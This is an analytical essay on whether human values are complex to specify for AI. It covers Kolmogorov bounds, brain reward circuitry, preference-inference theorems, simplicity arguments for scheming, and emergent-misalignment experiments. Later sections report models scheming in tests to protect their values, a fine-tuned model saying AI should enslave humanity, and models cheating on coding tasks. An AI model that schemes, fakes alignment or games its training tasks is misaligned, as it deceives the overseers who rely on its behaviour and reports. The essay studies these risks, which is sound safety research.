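In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone asking a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it, but the person also cared about her health and many other things the wish left out. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes the essay's main point: all the judgments a person would make have some finite Kolmogorov complexity, but "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

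Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016) gives a later, more exact definition, which says that an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences to do the right things without looking at humans any further. It illustrates this with a programmer who tries to teach an AI what worthwhile happiness is. After some examples, the AI proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. The programmer explains what is wrong with that, and the AI proposes a person living in a simulation. The programmer then explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

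The claim that human values take many bits to specify puts a lower bound on the length of their shortest description, and Chaitin showed that nobody can prove such a bound above a few kilobytes for any particular object. The evidence for the claim is that short proposals, such as maximising pleasure, keep leaving out things people care about. This is strong evidence against one-sentence theories of value, but it doesn't show whether a good specification would take ten kilobytes or ten gigabytes.

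The genome puts an upper bound on the innate part of human values. That part has to pass through DNA, so it fits in under a gigabyte, given a cell to read it. If only the tenth of the genome that selection preserves matters, the limit is 78 million bytes, which is as much as 13 million words of plain English and far more than any moral theory. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who traces human values back to natural selection.

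Yudkowsky has also argued that value is fragile: an AI given a slightly wrong specification of human values would create a world with little of what people care about. The number of bits in the specification has no bearing on whether this is true. A 256-bit key is useless if one bit is wrong, while a photograph that takes up megabytes still looks fine with a few wrong pixels.

### Byrnes's steering subsystem

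Steven Byrnes, who expects a simple learning algorithm to lead to superintelligence, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that every human desire, including the desire for compassion or justice, comes directly or indirectly from an innate reward function. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, acquires nearly all its content during life. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains inborn reflexes and drives and provides the rewards that train the learning subsystem.

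It isn't obvious how inborn rules about pain and sugar could make someone uneasy at the mere mention of a spider. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, explains Byrnes's answer in an interview with Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*:

1. The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own. One of its visual areas might respond to anything small and dark that moves quickly towards the body.
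2. This response triggers a flinch and a negative reward.
3. Part of another region, the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever the brain was representing just before it.
4. Those representations include the learned concept of a spider, so the word alone can later set off the fear.

The genome therefore needs no information about the word "spider". Marblestone's other example is the shame he would feel if Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast. LeCun and podcasts are too recent for evolution to have encoded either in the genome, but some crude inborn signals of status and disapproval could train a predictor that later responds to both.

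### A thousand lines of reward code

Marblestone's evidence comes from maps of the brain's cell types, which researchers make by sequencing the RNA in single cells. In the mouse brain, the steering regions have many more distinct and unusual types of neuron than the cortex. He thinks this is because the cortex repeats similar circuits and then learns, while an inborn reflex has to connect particular neurons without learning. Evolution could specify those connections with molecular wiring rules, but the neurons would need distinct labels.

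The evidence is suggestive but indirect. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, so many of their cell types may have little to do with values. Marblestone said nobody knows how all these cells are connected or exactly what they do. When Patel asked him how many letters of DNA the steering subsystem takes, Marblestone didn't know.

Patel thought the theory explained how such a small genome can build an intelligent brain. He said a reward function written in Python can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very little space. (He put the genome at three gigabytes, about four times its real size.) Byrnes had already estimated in a *Book review*, with low confidence, that reasonably complete pseudocode for the hypothalamus (a program outline in near-English) would run to a few thousand lines. At Kurzweil's 25 bytes a line,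 three thousand lines would take up 75 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the DNA that selection preserves.

However, a line of pseudocode such as "if a friend smiles, add reward" relies on other code to find a face, recognise a smile and decide who counts as a friend. Patel raised this problem himself, and Marblestone agreed that the steering subsystem's own senses are complicated. He thought this was all the more reason for much of the genome to go into wiring them. A thousand lines is better understood as a guess about the number of drives than as the length of a working program.

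Even a correct count of the drives wouldn't bound an adult's values. Let v be those values, d the drives, l the learning system and e everything the person has experienced. Then

K(v) ≤ K(d) + K(l) + K(e) + a small term

The thousand lines cover only d, the drives. Two people with nearly the same drives can become very different adults, one a monk and the other a soldier, and much of the difference comes from e, which includes their language, their families and the moral ideas of their time. An engineer with the code for the drives would still have to give the AI something like a human upbringing. The AI might also develop jealousy and a desire for revenge, since human drives produce those too.

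Neuroscientists would also have to work out from the brain's circuits what the code is, however short it may be.

### Turner's argument about learned concepts

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that evolution could not have written most human values into DNA directly. He starts with the problem of building an AI that values trees. The AI will learn the concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand which parts of the network will represent it, so nobody can write code in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are.

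A genome has the same problem because it is fixed before the brain learns anything. It can specify a circuit that detects cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place. But Turner thinks it can't specify one that fires exactly when a person is thinking about death, cheating on a partner, or someone's higher status.

These concepts might form in roughly the same place in every brain, which would let the genome refer to them by location. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, yet blind people care about others. After one discussion, he put the chance that the genome has direct access to several such concepts at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

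But a genome may not need the address, because it could encode a rough template and attach a drive to whichever learned neurons match it best. One commenter calls this proxy matching and gives imprinting as an example. A newly hatched gosling follows a large moving object nearby and then learns what its mother looks like in detail. If the object is a person, the gosling attaches to the person, a mistake one would expect from a rough template. Another commenter pointed out that animals had systems for regulating hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns to predict the signals from those systems, which ties the concept of food to hunger.

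Evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a broader objection in *The heritability of human values*. Genomes build spines and retinas without feedback from the adult body, so he saw no reason why they couldn't also build a fear of death. Turner agreed that selection has shaped people to avoid dying, but was asking how. A commenter noted that babies are born with a blink reflex but not with a fear of death in the abstract, which suggests that the fear develops much less directly.

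Turner's argument is convincing against a circuit that contains a ready-made definition of death. It is weaker against templates and learned predictors, which need few bits and seem to be enough for geese. Byrnes's account of the spider also depends on a learned predictor, and Turner largely accepts Byrnes's picture of the brain. Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as direct.

### Pointing to values in a trained model

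AI developers have an advantage over the genome because they can give a model instructions after it has learned. Let m be a trained language model and v a description of human values. The conditional complexity K(v|m) can be far smaller than K(v), because m already represents honesty, cruelty and many other concepts that people write about.

Two documents show roughly how long such instructions are. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, has been about 23,000 words long since January 2026. That is roughly 140 kilobytes of text, or 17 kilobytes if compressed to one bit per character. GPT-3's weights are 2.5 million times the uncompressed size. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, was about 60 pages long in 2025.

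These lengths aren't estimates of K(v). The documents describe how an assistant should behave, which is a small part of what people care about, and they use words like "harm" without fully defining them. Like the patch that turns an ape into a human, they are useless unless the recipient already has most of the information needed. In its constitution, Anthropic says it generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. This can work only if the model already understands most of what the rules would have spelled out.

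In 2023, Barnett thought GPT-4 had already changed the argument. He recalled that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, used to consider it a major problem to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. GPT-4 could answer ethical questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and anyone could read its answers. Developers could use a later version of such a model as the function. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them. He concluded that the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn values, because programmers can't write them out by hand.

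Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments, and that the hard part was getting it to prefer what humans prefer. He said the complexity of value matters because developers have to get something large and complicated into the AI's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are welcome but don't solve the main problem.

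Commenters reduced the dispute to a comparison of two programs, each only a few lines long. One asks GPT what is good, and the other dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers. Nobody thinks the second program solves alignment. A defender of Barnett answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and would know nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and follow its reasoning as it went. That difference is real, but it is unrelated to the length of the program.

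Barnett was right about description length. If "human values" means the judgments people give when asked, a short message to a good model now specifies them fairly well. This is less clear if the term means what people would want after long, careful reflection, because the model's training data contains few examples of that.

A small K(v|m) doesn't make the model act on v. With a better model, every goal takes fewer bits to specify, including harmful ones, because the model has concepts for those too. So we also need to know whether training will select good values over other goals that take just as few bits.

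### Goals and mistakes

An AI could infer people's values from their behavior instead of from written instructions. Because people make mistakes, it would also have to work out which of their actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to identify them.

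One model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill and bias. The person's behaviour, or policy π, is therefore p(R). An observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R.

Suppose Ben always chooses coffee over tea, even late at night, and then sleeps badly. All these accounts predict his choices perfectly:

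| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Chooses the drink with the highest immediate reward | 1 for coffee, 0 for tea | He wants coffee and makes no mistakes |
| Chooses the drink with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for coffee, 0 for tea | He wants to avoid coffee and always fails |
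| Gives too much weight to the next few minutes | Points for the taste of coffee and more for a good night's sleep | He gives in to temptation |

Most people would choose the last account. Watching Ben for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

Simplicity doesn't help either. Write p_π for the planner that produces the policy π whatever the rewards are, as in the first row. Running any correct planner on its reward function gives the policy, so

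K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Here c is the length of a few simple instructions. Going the other way, the first row's account is just the policy with a zero attached, so

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c

Together, these mean that no correct account of Ben can be more than 2c bits shorter than the first row. The same argument works for the second and third rows. The fourth row also has an opposite, in which Ben hates both the taste of coffee and a good night's sleep, and his planner reverses every reward before using it. Adding two minus signs takes only a few bits, so the two accounts are almost equally simple.

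The proof assumes a programming language in which operations like these are short. One could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest code, but the designer would already need to know which account is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that real biases contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this influence as a mistake has to specify the size of the mistake in each case. People's judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures and with the order of the questions. A standard simplicity prior gives an explanation of K bits a weight of 2^−K, so an account that is 20 bits longer starts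 out about a million times less likely.

An AI that guessed wrong could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result implying that if the AI assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some possible reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

The theorem doesn't show how much extra information the AI would need. Choosing between a reward function and its negative takes one bit. Ruling out the other strange accounts may also take only a few assumptions, for example that people usually get some of what they want and often regret what they do on impulse. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that people must already share many of them, because we constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and we often agree.

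Language models have read a vast number of such judgments, so they may well have picked up the assumptions. But the theorem still applies to what Ben writes about his regrets, because writing is behaviour too, and a planner that reverses every reward could produce it. Someone still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, which seems safe in everyday cases but doesn't follow from the data.

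### Whether training favours schemers

The last argument is about which goals training selects. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it wants power later, for some purpose of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined an argument for expecting schemers, which draws on work by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger:

1. Other things being equal, training favours simpler algorithms.
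2. The goal that developers intend, such as being helpful, harmless and honest, is specific and may be complex.
3. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to seek power, and so to play along in training. Training can therefore choose from a huge range of scheming goals, and some of them are likely to be simpler than the intended one.

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a simpler goal. His example is a model with a trillion parameters, at most 1% of which represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each uses at most a million parameters. A goal that needed only one parameter would then save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

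But a scheming model also has to represent the concept of honesty in order to fake it. Since both models need the concept, the relevant measure is the conditional complexity of the goal, given everything the model has learned. Carlsmith imagines the model's concepts as entries in a database, where a goal only has to contain the number of an entry. Even with 2⁵⁰ entries, or about a million billion, 50 bits can identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest scheming goal could save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could save at most about 14.

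Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith's preferred explanation is that a simpler goal frees up parameters for other uses, in which case 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matter. Hubinger seems to have in mind something closer to the simplicity prior, where each extra bit halves a model's chance of being selected. A 50-bit difference then changes the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, enough to decide which model is selected. More training data wouldn't correct this, because a successful schemer behaves just as the intended model would.

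The same sensitivity can also work against schemers. A schemer may need extra machinery to reason about when to play along and when to stop. If that machinery takes more than 50 bits, about as much as six characters of text, the schemer loses its advantage. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) points out that older arguments usually considered only the simplicity of the goal, when what matters is the simplicity of all the weights involved in pursuing it. Nobody can yet measure the simplicity of those weights to within 50 bits.

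Carlsmith also finds the argument's prediction implausible. If training selected very strongly for the simplest goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, just because hydrogen is easy to specify. Goals that come up often in training, including the intended one, are probably easier for a model to adopt. The clearest case of scheming so far supports him. According to *The behavioral selection model*, Claude 3 Opus schemed in some tests to protect animal welfare and in others to remain harmless. Both are recognisable moral concerns, and neither looks like the simplest long-term goal available.

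Some people argue from the number of scheming goals instead of their simplicity. They say that if far more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour, training will probably produce a goal that leads to scheming. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Of the networks that fit the training data, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet training regularly finds ones that succeed. This is a good reply to anyone who treats all the possibilities as equally likely, but it doesn't show which goals training favours.

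*The behavioral selection model* lists other influences that might matter more than 50 bits. Training may favour faster reasoning, which would put schemers at a disadvantage because they also reason about their long-term plans. Models also tend to stay close to what they learned in pretraining, and may never try some of the misconduct that training would have rewarded. Overall, Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals than non-schemers, but that the difference may be very small. That seems right, so experiments on trained models will have to settle how likely scheming is.

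### Small changes with broad effects

Experiments since 2025 have shown how little it can take to change a model's behavior. In work published in Nature in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. The effect did not appear when the examples included a request for insecure code for use in a computer security class, so a few words of context changed what the model learned from the same code.

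The change to the weights can be tiny. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same kind of broad misconduct in a model with 14 billion parameters by training a single rank-1 adapter with fewer than 20,000. Rank-1 adapters were also the smallest kind that Thinking Machines used for mathematics.

Small changes can also improve conduct. OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour in a model that had gone wrong in this way by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave elsewhere. Adding a line to the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented most of the wider misconduct, although the models still cheated on the tasks. *The behavioral selection model* describes this technique, called inoculation prompting, as a way to bring the instructions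 closer to what training rewards.

As with the 13 parameters that improved a model's mathematics, these small changes probably work because the model already contains most of what they need. The model has learned from text by and about both decent people and villains, so a few bits are enough to move it towards either. This supports Barnett's view that good values are easy to specify with a trained model. It also supports Yudkowsky's worry, because bad values are easy to specify too, and developers can shift a model towards them unintentionally.

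The experiments measured what models wrote in tests, which may not reveal why they wrote it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that two models can behave almost identically in training and very differently once people use them, if they had different motives for behaving well.
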